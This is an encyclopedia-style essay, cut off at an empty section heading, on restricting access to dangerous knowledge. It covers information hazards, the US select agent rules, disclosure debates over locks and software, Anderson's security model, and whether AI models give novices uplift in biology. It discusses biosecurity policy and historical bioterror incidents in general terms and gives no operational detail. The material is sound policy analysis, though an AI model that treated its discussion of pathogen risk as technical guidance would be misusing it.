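# Gatekeeping of dangerous knowledge: whom access restrictions keep out, and who controls them

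## What counts as dangerous knowledge and how access to it is restricted

Gatekeeping of dangerous knowledge means limiting who can have certain technical knowledge, or the related materials and tools, because some people could use them to do great harm. Governments do this through secrecy laws and licences, journals by cutting or declining papers, funders by attaching conditions to grants, and AI companies by making their models refuse some requests. Most of the debate today concerns biology, computer security and AI. Critics argue that restrictions mainly stop honest people, because determined attackers evade them, obtain permission, or already have access through their work. Defenders reply that few would-be attackers are that capable, and that imperfect restrictions can still be worthwhile. Others favour managed access, which keeps the restrictions but gives verified people access in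 tiers, with stricter checks for riskier material.

Here, a *gate* is any rule or system that gives some people access to knowledge, data, materials or an AI capability and refuses others. The *gatekeeper* is the person or body that decides who gets access. A *legitimate user* is someone who wants access for research, medicine, defence, teaching or another lawful purpose.

### Dual-use knowledge and information hazards

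Dual-use knowledge serves legitimate purposes but could also help someone cause serious harm. Taken literally, this covers much of biology, since understanding how a disease spreads can help people stop it or spread it. Regulators therefore needed a narrower category. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, coined the term *dual-use research of concern*. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) gives the definition as research that can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or materiel. The word "directly" narrows the definition most. According to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), the board wanted to stress that only a small set of experiments should raise significant issues.

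The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied a more general concept. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. (Falsehoods do plenty of damage too, but Bostrom sets them aside.) The paper sorts these hazards by how the information travels and by the kind of harm that results. Three of its categories matter most for questions of access:

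- A *data hazard* comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon.
- An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without the details. A capable team that learns that a fission bomb is possible can work out much of the rest.
- An *attention hazard* comes from pointing at something that is already public. An attacker has countless options and must search among them, so anyone who singles out the most potent ones shortens the search.

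All three can produce what Bostrom calls an enemy hazard: an adversary obtains information, becomes stronger and so poses a greater threat.

Attention hazards make it awkward to restrict access to knowledge, because a visible restriction draws attention to what it covers. Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, and gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after the British government tried to ban it. It is hard to know how often this happens. Nonlinear, an incubator for projects concerned with the long-term future, points out in its summaries of writing on information hazards that successful suppression leaves no story behind, so a handful of famous failures can't show the rate. Bostrom also leaves the policy question open, since he catalogues ways in which knowledge can do harm but expressly declines to weigh them against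 its benefits.

### Four things a gate can restrict

Ideas, detailed methods and data, physical materials, and AI capabilities behave very differently once somebody tries to restrict them.

Ideas are the hardest to contain because people can share them in conversation or arrive at them independently, and nobody can take them back. Nonlinear's summaries suggest asking how many other people have a piece of information or soon will. If only a few do, it may make sense to control the information, but if many do, it is usually better to restrict how it is used. For example, the general principle of a nuclear bomb is no longer secret, so governments concentrate on stopping people from building one.

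Detailed methods and data are easier to separate from the rest of a paper. An author can report what an experiment found without explaining how to repeat it. Withholding the details helps only if they are hard to reconstruct from the finding. That varies from case to case, and outsiders are badly placed to judge it.

Materials have a location. An inspector can count vials, look at locks and ask who has a key. (Living cultures complicate this, since they multiply and an inventory of them is never quite like an inventory of gold bars.)

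AI capabilities are the newest of the four. When a model runs on its developer's computers, the developer can refuse individual requests and close accounts. The developer gives up that control by releasing an *open-weight model*, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A capability can matter even when the underlying ideas and data are already public, because a model may help a novice understand what they could not have understood alone.

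Restricting access to one of the four does not restrict access to the others. American laws regulate who may hold dangerous pathogens, but the National Academies point out that these laws set no requirements for publishing results. A person barred from keeping a bacterium may still read every published paper about it. Similarly, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) forbids federal funding for certain experiments but exempts purely computational research, including the design of novel biological agents on a computer, unless a foreign "entity of concern" takes part.

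### The main kinds of gate

| Gate | Who decides | What the gatekeeper checks | What a refused person loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| State secrecy | Government officials | Security clearance and need to know | The information, and often any idea of what it contains |
| Withheld or redacted publication | Authors, editors and funders | The manuscript; readers only if a separate channel exists for them | The missing details, along with every other reader |
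| Registration of laboratories and staff | A regulator, with help from the police | Premises, planned work and each person's record | Lawful possession of the material |
| Controlled dataset | The holder of the data, or a committee | Identity, institution and stated purpose | The data, though usually not the findings drawn from them |
| Restricted AI model | The developer | The request, the user, or both | One answer, or the whole capability |

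State secrecy has limited reach over science in the United States, although it looks like the most powerful of these restrictions. The National Academies explain that officials may classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced for it, with exceptions for information about nuclear weapons and for patent applications whose disclosure might harm national security. A 1985 directive from President Reagan, which successive administrations have reaffirmed, says that fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible and that classification is the tool for controlling federally funded university research when security requires it. Export controls fill part of the gap, since they can require a licence before a scientist shares certain non-public technical data with a foreigner, even one working in the same American laboratory. They do not cover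 exchanges between US citizens inside the country.

In the large area that remains, the government can ask researchers to withhold material but cannot order them to, as a dispute over bird flu showed. In December 2011 the biosecurity advisory board reviewed two papers on influenza viruses with enhanced transmissibility and unanimously recommended against publishing them unless the authors removed parts of the methods. It also wanted a way to give the removed parts to researchers with a legitimate need. By the following March the board had received more information about the work, and it was clear that the government could not compel anyone to withhold the material. The board then voted to publish revised versions. A 2012 policy allowed funding agencies to request voluntary redactions in future cases. When the National Academies reported in 2017, the White House science office knew of no agency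 that had done so.

Funders can act before the knowledge exists. Under the 2026 policy, the U.S. Government will not pay for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat, among other listed outcomes, and that could have significant negative consequences for society. Scientists must state in writing whether a proposal falls under the definition. Doubtful cases go to a single independent review body, which should normally give its recommendation within 90 days and may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project raises no concern. A scientist whose proposal is refused loses federal money, but stopping privately funded work would take new legislation, according to the policy. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, notes that earlier frameworks used a limited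 list of pathogens, whereas the new one is based on the potential consequences of the research. This test catches research that a list would miss, but it is harder to apply and leaves more to the gatekeeper's judgement.

The board wanted a channel for the removed bird flu methods that would have been a controlled dataset, which its holder releases case by case and only some people may see. Sometimes the list of what is dangerous needs the same protection. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders against a list of hazardous sequences, but an open list would be what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. Nonlinear describes a proposal from the SecureDNA project under which almost nobody except a hazard's discoverers would learn that anyone considers it hazardous.

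Who can get dangerous knowledge from an AI model depends largely on whether the gatekeeper assesses the request or the person making it. A general-purpose chatbot must judge mostly by wording, and a student revising for an exam can type the same sentence as somebody planning an attack, so the developer must either answer both or refuse both. A programme for approved users checks identity, employer and purpose instead, and can give a hospital laboratory or a network-security team answers that the public version withholds. However, somebody has to approve the users, and a person without the right affiliation may lose access to the whole capability rather than one answer.

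### A full gate: the US select agent rules

The most complete working example is the American system for *select agents*, pathogens and toxins whose possession and transfer the government regulates because someone could use them as weapons. Congress built the system in stages, each closing a gap that an incident had exposed.

The first came after a man bought plague bacteria by mail order in 1995. The Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996 required the health secretary to list dangerous agents and regulate their transfer. Morse, who co-chaired the federal committee that drafted the framework, recounts that the regulation took effect in April 1997 with 42 agents and toxins on the list. Anyone who shipped or received one had to register with the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). From the start, Congress also instructed the regulators to keep the agents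 available for research and education.

A laboratory that already had a pathogen did not have to register if it never sent the pathogen to anyone else. This became a problem in autumn 2001, when letters containing anthrax spores infected 22 people and killed five of them. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) asked the CDC which laboratories held the strain used in the letters, and the CDC's list was probably incomplete.

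The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 made it a crime to possess a biological agent of a type or in a quantity not reasonably justified by a peaceful purpose, and it barred several classes of "restricted person" from access to select agents. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of June 2002 extended the registration requirement, which had covered transfers, to possession and use, and it gave the government power to inspect. Under Title 18 of the U.S. Code, a restricted person who knowingly possesses a select agent now faces up to ten years in prison, and anyone else who knowingly possesses one without registration faces up to five.

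Getting through the gate takes two approvals. The laboratory submits its facility details, the agents it wants, the work it plans, the rooms it will use and the names of everyone who will have access. Inspectors then visit before the regulators issue a certificate. Each named person also undergoes a *security risk assessment*, an electronic records check by the FBI that lasts three years. The check looks for membership of one of nine categories in the U.S. Code:

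- people under indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison
- people with a conviction for such a crime, whatever sentence they received
- fugitives from justice
- unlawful users of controlled drugs
- foreigners who are in the country illegally
- people whom a court or similar body has found, in the statute's old wording, to be "a mental defective", or whom an authority has committed to a mental institution
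- nationals of states that the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent US residents, and anyone who acts for such a state
- people with a dishonourable discharge from the US armed forces
- members or agents of terrorist organisations

The rules originally treated every agent alike. Since a 2010 executive order, the most dangerous agents, initially 13, have formed a "Tier 1" with stricter requirements: three physical barriers, intrusion detection, yearly briefings on insider threats, and an assessment of each person's suitability that continues after they are granted access. Tier 1 is a small-scale example of managed access. According to Morse, Germany introduced no new biosecurity legislation after 2001 and relies on biosafety law dating back to 1900, which aims more at safe handling by legitimate researchers than at keeping out terrorists.

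At the end of 2012, by Morse's account, the American system covered more than 400 facilities and over 13,171 approved people. It has shrunk since. The Federal Select Agent Program, in its annual report for 2024, counted 230 registered organisations and 8,902 people. The report does not explain the long decline, though the three organisations that withdrew that year said they no longer needed the agents. (What the rules have cost research is a separate and disputed matter.)

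The same report shows that the personal check rarely ends in refusal. The programme granted 4,210 approvals in 2024, including renewals, and refused 18 people, about one for every 234 approvals. Seven of the 18 were in the country illegally, six had a serious conviction, three used drugs unlawfully, one was under indictment and one fell into the mental-health category. Four appealed and none succeeded. Nobody was refused under the terrorism categories. The check presumably also deters people who expect to fail it, but no one can count them. The figures are no evidence that the check catches plotters, and someone with bad intentions but a clean past could pass it.

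### Three complaints that need separating

Critics of a system like this often run together three objections that call for different evidence.

One criticism is that access restrictions stop the wrong people. This is *wrongful refusal*, the refusal of a legitimate user or a harmless request. To show it, a critic needs to know who was turned away or gave up, and what they would have done with access. The 18 refusals of 2024 are a poor measure because they leave out scientists who chose another field to avoid the paperwork.

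The gate can also leak in two ways. *Bypass* means getting equivalent knowledge or capability from a source outside the gate. Many select agents, for instance, occur in nature. *Infiltration* means getting through the gate, or joining the gatekeeper's staff or partners, under false pretences or with hidden intent. The anthrax in the 2001 letters presumably came from a federal laboratory, which is why so much of the Tier 1 rules concerns insiders.

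The last complaint is that the wrong people control access. *Capture* is a gatekeeper's use of its power to serve its own interests, or those of a state, firm or faction, instead of safety. Even without capture, a list of restricted agents can leave much room for aims other than preventing an attack. Morse reports that economic consequences and effects on trade agreements were of paramount importance in choosing the agricultural select agents. This was not capture, because Congress asked for economic criteria.

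Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. Looser entry criteria reduce wrongful refusals but may admit an infiltrator. Deeper background checks make infiltration harder but turn away more honest applicants, and they don't prevent bypass, because people who bypass the gatekeeper are never checked. Addressing capture requires outside scrutiny and a working right of appeal, and a gatekeeper can lack both whether its criteria are strict or lax.

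## The case against restriction: it falls mainly on honest people

Wrongful refusal, bypass and infiltration can occur separately, but opponents of gatekeeping think they have a common cause. A rule restrains people who are willing to obey it, and the people worth worrying about mostly aren't. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Capable attackers already know the restricted material, or can get it from somewhere other than the gatekeeper.
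2. Honest people obey the restriction and bear its cost in refusals, delays, paperwork and projects they never start.
3. Defenders need the knowledge more widely than attackers do. One burglar who can open a lock is enough for a burglary, but every owner of that lock has to hear about the flaw before all of them are safe.
4. A gatekeeper's position attracts people it should exclude, and secrecy corrupts those who hold it.

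Critics conclude that restriction weakens defenders more than attackers, and so leaves everyone less safe. This is a stronger claim than that honest people bear most of the burden. Nearly everyone screened at an airport is honest, but few people think that settles whether airports should screen passengers.

### The lock-picking dispute

The argument is much older than computers. In 1641 John Wilkins, an English clergyman, defended his book on ciphers by saying that if people had to conceal every useful invention that someone could abuse, nobody could lawfully practise any art or science. A quarrel about locks produced a fuller version two centuries later.

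A. C. Hobbs, an American locksmith, came to London for the Great Exhibition of 1851 and announced that he could easily pick any lock made in England. In July, in front of eleven witnesses, he opened a strong-room door lock by Chubb, a leading maker, in 25 minutes and locked it again in seven. He then took up a challenge from the rival firm of Bramah, which had for years displayed a padlock in its Piccadilly window and offered 200 guineas to anyone who could pick it. Picking it took him 51 hours over 16 days. Bramah paid under protest, complaining that nobody had watched Hobbs at work and that he had screwed an apparatus to the surrounding wood, which a burglar could hardly do to an iron door without someone noticing.

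Many people thought it wrong to discuss such things in print. Hobbs and Dodd, in *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853), disagreed. "Rogues are very keen in their profession", they wrote, and already knew more about picking locks than any book could teach them. If a lock was weak, dishonest people would be the first to make use of the fact, so honest people had better hear of it too. They compared the case to a recent scandal over watered-down milk, in which the milkmen had learned nothing from the exposure and their customers had learned to be careful. (Later writers usually credit the passage to Hobbs alone. According to the preface, Hobbs supplied material and corrected the sheets, George Dodd put the text together, and Charles Tomlinson revised it. Hobbs also had locks of his own to promote.)

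The makers' response supports the case for publicity. Bramah's staff took the padlock apart afterwards and found that it was about forty years old. It had iron parts where the firm now used steel, a keyhole three times too large and a notch twice its proper width. The firm reported in 1853 that it had corrected all these faults. Chubb also changed its design.

But the same book also contains material for the other side. It quotes a writer in *Fraser's Magazine* who pointed out that the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had explained the method nearly twenty years earlier, and that very few people knew this, "fortunately for our safes and strong boxes". So even a method published in a famous reference work can remain little known. The book also reprints Chubb's description of how professional burglars worked. They bribed servants and had false keys made, which in modern terms is infiltration and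 bypass, but they quietly dropped the plan if they judged the safeguards too strong. If Chubb, himself a lockmaker, was right, good locks deterred even skilled thieves.

The dispute came back in 2002. Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher at AT&T Labs, had begun to wonder whether the methods of cryptology would work on things other than computers. In *Keep it secret, stupid!*, Blaze (2003) recalls reading everything about locks he could find. He then published a way for someone with the key to one door in an office building or school to make a master key for the whole building. Locksmiths sent him angry email calling him irresponsible, according to eWeek's *To Tell or Not to Tell*. But locksmiths and criminals had known the technique for over a century, as Schneier (2003) pointed out in *Locks and Full Disclosure*, while the customers who bought these systems had no idea. Designs that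 resisted the attack had failed in the market because buyers did not know why they would want one.

This supports the third premise better than anything Hobbs did. The attackers and the sellers already had the knowledge, but the people at risk did not. Blaze observes in *Is it harmful to discuss security vulnerabilities?* that computer security adopted Hobbs's reasoning while locksmiths drifted back to secrecy, and he wonders whether the locksmiths' silence protects their profession more than their clients.

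### Anderson's equivalence result

In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson tried to work out whether openness helps attackers or defenders more. He restated the result in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*. A system is "open" here if people can easily find its flaws, for example by reading the source code, and "closed" if they can't.

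The proof uses reliability growth theory, which engineers developed to predict how software improves with testing. Suppose each bug has its own rate ε, the chance that a single random test will trigger it. The bug then survives *t* tests with probability e^(−εt), and testers remove it as soon as it appears. Obvious bugs disappear first and obscure ones linger. After a long period of testing, the bugs that still matter follow a characteristic distribution, with density *K*/ε. This means there are about as many with rates between one in a thousand and one in ten thousand as between one in a million and one in ten million. Adding up their contributions gives the chance that the next test will fail:

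E(t) = ∫ ε · (K/ε) · e^(−εt) dε ≈ K/t

The constant *K* depends on the quality of the original code. A program needs roughly 10,000 hours of testing before it will run for 10,000 hours between failures, and engineers noticed this long before anyone explained it.

If the system is closed, bugs become λ times harder to find. (Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature software.) If the testers had full access and only the attacker lacks it, the attacker's chance of success per attempt falls to *K*/λ*t*, so secrecy has helped. But if the testers lacked full access too, they have done only 1/λ as much effective testing and left more bugs behind, so the failure rate for someone with full access would be λ*K*/*t*. The attacker's lack of access divides this by λ and returns it to *K*/*t*, because closing the system has hindered both sides equally.

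Anderson disagrees with readers who took this to mean that open systems are no better than closed ones in practice. He compares his theorem to one in economics which proves that all well-behaved auctions raise the same revenue under ideal conditions. In practice, governments that sold radio spectrum under slightly different rules raised very different sums. The auction theorem is useful because designers can use it to work out which departures from the ideal to look for.

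Strictly, then, the result is a tie, which does not establish the third premise. It still helps the critics, because if closing a system makes no difference to security in the long run, any burden it places on honest people is a pure loss.

For gatekeeping in general, the intermediate result of *K*/λ*t* matters more than the tie, because it describes the situation a gate is meant to create, with defenders inside and attackers outside. Anderson thinks this situation won't last in commercial software because outside users outnumber the testers. Dozens of salaried testers may see the source code, but tens of thousands of users then try the product without it, and their effort soon far exceeds the testers' even if λ is as high as 100. In a field where most of the useful defensive work comes from people who could pass the gate, restriction would have the advantage instead of tying with openness.

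The tie also depends on several assumptions: there are enough bugs for statistics to work, the bugs are independent and identically distributed, people discover them at random, and somebody fixes each one as soon as it is found, without adding new ones. Anderson spends most of the paper on what happens when these assumptions fail. Three of the failures bear on access restrictions.

Software fixes come late. IBM used to repair bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them, and when Anderson wrote, most network attacks used flaws that already had a patch.

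Bugs can also be related to one another. The processors that protect cash-machine PINs attracted little outside attention for about twenty years. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. This could be a warning against obscurity, which had let the flaws accumulate, or evidence that obscurity had worked for two decades.

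An attacker has a structural advantage when a system has many rare bugs. Anderson imagines a million bugs, each of which would take a tester a billion hours to find on average. An attacker would find one of them in about 1,000 hours. A defender who worked for a million hours would find about a thousand, with about a one in a thousand chance that the attacker's bug was among them.

The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that disclosure could do net harm if flaws really are independent. Finding and publishing one flaw would then barely improve the patched software, since so many others remain, but would make every unpatched copy trivial to attack. The economists Arora, Telang and Xu instead recommended either faster disclosure or more liability for vendors. Anderson is closer to their view because he found that vendors did little without the threat of eventual publication. One firm spent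 its whole grace period arguing about which department was to blame. He describes how Citibank obtained a court order in 2003 against reporting flaws in cash-machine systems. He and his colleagues published their attacks in the days just before the hearing, and people downloaded the report more than 110,000 times.

### When nobody can write a patch

Outside software, the assumption that matters most is that a known weakness can be fixed. A software vendor can write a patch once and copy it to every machine at almost no cost, so a discovery that helps an attacker also leads fairly directly to a defence. Learning how a pathogen could become more dangerous doesn't make anyone immune to it. Somebody has to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine and persuade people to take it, and for some pathogens nobody has managed to develop one.

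In Anderson's model, testing lowers the failure rate only if defenders can remove the flaws they find. If they can't, opening the system makes the attacker λ times more effective without helping the defender, so the effects that produced the tie no longer cancel out.

The contrast is one of degree, though, because what matters is how long people stay exposed after a discovery. An office that ignores security updates for two years is rather like an unvaccinated population. Exposure can also change over time. The microbiologists Casadevall and Relman point out in *Microbial threat lists* (2010) that when smallpox vaccination was universal, nobody would have regarded the virus as the weapon it is today, because most people were immune. Countries stopped vaccinating after eradication, which in effect withdrew the patch. Casadevall and Relman think the same could happen with polio, which is not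 on the US list of select agents.

Opponents of restriction reply that if the problem in biology is a lack of defences, slowing the search for them is especially harmful. Casadevall and Relman make this argument against the select agent list. One of the criteria for listing a pathogen is whether vaccines and treatments are available. Listing then makes research on the pathogen slower and more expensive, which may delay a vaccine that would have made it less dangerous. Regulators have acknowledged the problem at least once, when they took the fungus that causes soybean rust off the list partly because farmers urgently needed research on how to control it.

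The evidence that this happens on a large scale is thinner. Casadevall and Relman searched a database of medical papers for work on two features of the anthrax bacterium that contribute to disease. They found 1,049 entries on its toxins, which scientists can study in an exempt strain, and 171 on its capsule, which at the time they could study only in strains covered by the rules. They call this a tenfold gap and attribute it to regulation, but their own figures show a gap of about sixfold. They also did not compare the years before and after the rules, so the gap could equally reflect a long-standing interest in the toxins, some of which have possible uses in cancer treatment. They admit that there is no good way to measure research that people decide not to do.

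An unregistered laboratory that isolates a listed microbe from a patient or the soil must destroy the sample or transfer it to a registered laboratory. Casadevall and Relman report anecdotal evidence that many laboratories destroyed their collections when the rules came in, because transfers were so complicated. Investigators use such collections to trace outbreaks to their source, so a law against bioterrorism may have made bioterrorists harder to identify. A list also directs attention to the microbes on it. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* gives the example of Zika, which experts had hardly anticipated would emerge as a pandemic threat.

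The list has shrunk since 2010. *Trimming tiers* reports that it had grown to 79 agents by 2008, and that regulators cut it to 66 after the executive order that also created the stricter Tier 1. This answers part of the complaint, but the reasoning behind the complaint still holds because the agents that most need a vaccine are the most likely to stay on the list.

Secrecy can also prevent outsiders from noticing dangerous work. In an essay on the hazards of biological information, Crawford, Adamson and Ladish give an example from the early 1970s. A graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory mentioned to fellow students that the group might use a virus to carry bacterial DNA into animal cells. A scientist named Pollack heard of this and reminded Berg that the virus could make human cells in culture look like tumour cells, which Berg's group had not fully considered. If the plan had been confidential,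 Pollack might never have warned them.

But Crawford and colleagues take the risks of sharing just as seriously, and one of their reasons counts against the first premise. Biosecurity researchers are often better educated and more inventive than the people they worry about, and probably far outnumber them. A published idea can therefore be new to an attacker even when experts find it obvious. Someone who would like to start an epidemic usually lacks the kind of expertise that Hobbs's rogues had in their trade.

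### Kantrowitz on secrecy and corruption

The fourth premise is about the gatekeepers. Its best-known source is *The Weapon of Openness*, an essay by the engineer Arthur Kantrowitz (1989). The title comes from the physicist Niels Bohr, who held that a dictatorship's best weapon is secrecy and a democracy's is openness. Kantrowitz defines openness as public access to the information needed for public decisions. He grants that openness also strengthens adversaries, but claims that an open society gains more from it than they do over a long peacetime rivalry.

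The first of his two reasons concerns mistakes. People can correct an ordinary error without embarrassing anyone powerful, but a *cherished error* is one that powerful people want to keep for prestige, politics or money. In open science, rivals attack cherished errors at conferences and in journals. In a secret project, critics can appeal only to their superiors, so the argument becomes a political contest conducted in technical language.

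The other reason is corruption. Kantrowitz writes that access to classified information is the main source of power for many insiders, and that the ones who get ahead have learned to use it. He points to President Reagan's 1982 executive order, which forbade officials to classify information to hide crimes, inefficiency or embarrassment, or to restrain competition. Kantrowitz treats this list as a description of what officials actually do with secrecy. As more of them get away with it, he argues, others copy them. *Security Classification of Information* describes a related abuse, in which officials claim special knowledge they cannot share, so that citizens and even most of Congress have to accept their decisions on trust.

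Kantrowitz's most effective example is cryptography. The National Security Agency (NSA), which had tried to limit academic work on codes in the 1970s, objected that a handful of mathematicians with no access to its secrets might show other countries that their codes were insecure. Kantrowitz argued in response that if a few outsiders could discover what foreign secret services had missed, they could presumably do the same for the American one.

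He still thinks secrecy is justified for submarine positions and decoy warhead designs, and that it can work well for a short time in an emergency. In his view, the scientific organisations of the Second World War succeeded because their recruits brought the habits of open science with them and the war ended before those habits decayed.

Kantrowitz cites little evidence, however, and later readers have questioned whether the damage accumulates. If secrecy does a steady amount of harm, a government can weigh that harm against the benefits and may choose to accept it indefinitely. The harm must eventually outweigh the benefits only if it keeps growing. The NSA and the large defence contractors have worked in secret for decades with no decline that is obvious from outside. IBM and the NSA also knew of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, years before academics published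 it. Private companies routinely develop products in secret, and many do very well. Kantrowitz's sympathisers answer that companies face competition and must eventually show their products, whereas an agency can hide its failures for good. That may be right, but then neither side can learn much from how well a secret agency appears to be doing.

The essay gives reasons to expect insiders to misuse secrecy for their careers and budgets, but this supports only half of the fourth premise. The other half, that gatekeeping jobs attract people who want to cause a catastrophe, still needs evidence from real cases of infiltration.

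### Which premises the conclusion needs

The argument can most easily do without its fourth premise, because the other three imply that gatekeepers do more harm than good even if they are honest and competent. If only the fourth premise is true, it counts against secret and unaccountable gatekeepers but has little force against a regulator that publishes its rules, its criteria and the number of people it refuses.

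If legitimate users can get access quickly and cheaply, the restriction hardly burdens them, and critics can object only that it is pointless. That is a weak complaint about a rule that causes so little trouble. This is why supporters of managed access put so much effort into making approval easy.

The third premise holds only in some fields. It is convincing for master keys, where building owners could have bought better locks. It is much weaker for a detailed method of making a pathogen more dangerous, when knowing the method doesn't lead to a countermeasure. Advocates of openness can still point to the wider research that leads to vaccines, but this supports access to samples and general findings more than publishing every method. If the knowledge has no defensive use, their complaint is about lost science and wasted effort, and the claim that restriction makes people less safe has to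 rest on the first premise.

The argument therefore depends mostly on premise one. If every serious attacker can get the material elsewhere, any real burden on honest people is enough to condemn the restriction. If some can't, the critics have to show that the loss to defenders is greater than the harm prevented, and it isn't enough to say that determined attackers will get through. Casadevall and Relman grant that the select agent rules make an important potential contribution for the smallpox virus, which no longer circulates, and for Ebola, which is hard to obtain in nature. For pathogens that occur in soil or dead animals, they say the rules would hinder a malicious person but could not be expected to stop a determined one.

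A restriction can matter even when people could get round it, because they don't always do so. Morse reports that the man who bought plague bacteria by mail in 1995 had training in microbiology and ties to a white supremacist group. He used a forged letterhead to order the bacterium from a commercial supplier instead of looking for it in nature, and aroused suspicion by phoning to complain that the parcel hadn't arrived. The police found the vials unopened in his car. By contrast, Crawford and colleagues recount that New Zealand's government refused permission in 1997 to release a rabbit-killing virus as pest control, but the virus soon began to spread anyway. The authorities believe that farmers had smuggled it in.

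## The case for restriction: most potential attackers are not experts

Supporters of restriction think that most people who might misuse biology or AI are much less skilled than the professional burglars Hobbs wrote about, and less likely to take the trouble to get round a restriction. They conclude that a rule can lower the risk even if it would never stop an expert.

In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argue that the same information can be dangerous in one person's hands and useless in another's, so the choice shouldn't be treated as a single scale from openness to secrecy. Even with perfect knowledge of nuclear weapons, only something like a state could build one, whereas a single person can exploit a flaw in banking software. Before sharing a finding, it therefore helps to know how many people might misuse it, whether they have the money, equipment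 and practical skill to do so, and whether they would have discovered it anyway.

If there are many unsophisticated attackers, publishing even an easy discovery removes an obstacle for all of them at once, because most of them might never make it themselves. If the only plausible attackers are a few sophisticated groups, they have probably made the discovery already or soon will, so publishing it does little harm and helps everybody else. This second argument is roughly Hobbs's position.

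This analysis favours secrecy in some cases and openness in others. In 2001 Australian researchers trying to control mice reported that a modified mousepox virus had killed vaccinated animals, which raised the fear that someone could alter smallpox in a similar way. Lewis and colleagues think publication needed an unusually good justification here, because the worst outcome would threaten civilisation and the finding gave an attacker a large part of what they would need to know. They lean towards openness for a botulinum toxin that scientists identified in 2013. Its discoverers withheld the genetic sequence because no existing antitoxin seemed to work, which also kept it from laboratories that might have developed one. When other laboratories obtained the bacterium, their results contradicted the claim about antitoxins. An attacker would also have needed considerable skill to make a weapon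 from the sequence.

The bird flu papers are harder to judge because publishing the details could help an attacker, while withholding them could make the natural virus harder to monitor.

### How much a partial barrier helps

*Who Should We Fear More*, a paper in the journal *Health Security*, combines the number of attackers and their skill in one model. An attack is a chain of independent steps. The chance of completing a step rises with an actor's power along an S-shaped curve, and powerful actors are much rarer than weak ones. If an actor with power *x* completes each step with probability *s*(*x*), and an attack takes *n* steps, the expected number of successes at that level of power is proportional to

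x^(−α) · s(x)^n

where α measures how quickly actors become scarcer as power increases.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 amateurs each have a 50% chance of completing each step of an attack, ten experts each have a 95% chance, and all of them try. If the attack takes ten steps, about one amateur and six experts succeed. If it takes only three, about 125 amateurs and eight or nine experts succeed. The paper finds the same pattern: a powerful actor is the most likely culprit when there are many steps, but weaker actors quickly become more likely culprits as steps are removed. A restriction that keeps a few steps in place can therefore prevent most of the successful attacks, even if it does little to stop experts.

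When the steps of an attack differ in difficulty, the hardest one largely determines who succeeds, so restricting access to an easy one achieves little. Lewis and colleagues similarly compare a dangerous project to a puzzle in which the pieces that are hardest to find are the most hazardous. The hardest piece to find may be practical know-how that no paper contains.

The biologist Kevin Esvelt (2022), in *Delay, Detect, Defend*, applies this reasoning to pandemics. He estimates that fewer than 25 states would be interested in pandemic agents, against more than 1,000 extremists who would like to use one for coercion and more than 1,000 "zealots" who want mass death. Most zealots could not do original research, but a few could follow a published method. Esvelt thinks perhaps 30,000 people with doctorates have the skills to follow the simplest ones. They lack a credible example of a virus that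 would cause a new pandemic, and publishing one would remove that obstacle for all of them.

Esvelt calculates that identifying such viruses publicly would kill a hundred people for every one it might save. His estimate assumes a 1% chance each year that someone deliberately releases a given virus. He calls that conservative, but his main evidence is that people such as the Unabomber and a trained virologist in the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo have existed. If the true chance were a hundred times lower, the deaths would roughly equal the lives saved.

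The model is awkward for supporters of restriction because, as long as an attack takes many steps, the person to worry about is quite capable. Amateurs become the main danger only after technology has removed most of the difficulty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that AI can do this by interpreting scattered information and tailoring advice to a particular user. Experiments with novices have given mixed results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%. In a physical laboratory, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) found no increase in how many novices completed the main sequence of tasks, although AI helped them with one part. So few people in either group finished that the comparison is weak, and models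 have improved a great deal since mid-2025.

Novices may also be the wrong people to test. Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, argued in a January 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that people of middling ability gain most from AI, because beginners tend to fail even with help and the most capable groups hardly need any. He suspects that AI companies focused on novices partly because undergraduates are cheaper to recruit than people with PhDs. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, the defence analyst Al Mauroni quotes a related complaint from Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson that a fixation on the "lone wolf virus terrorist" draws attention away from states and terrorist groups.

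If Moulange is right, the case for restriction survives, but it is harder to make. A rule would have to slow down trained scientists who lack one particular specialism, as well as stop beginners.

### Buying time and keeping options open

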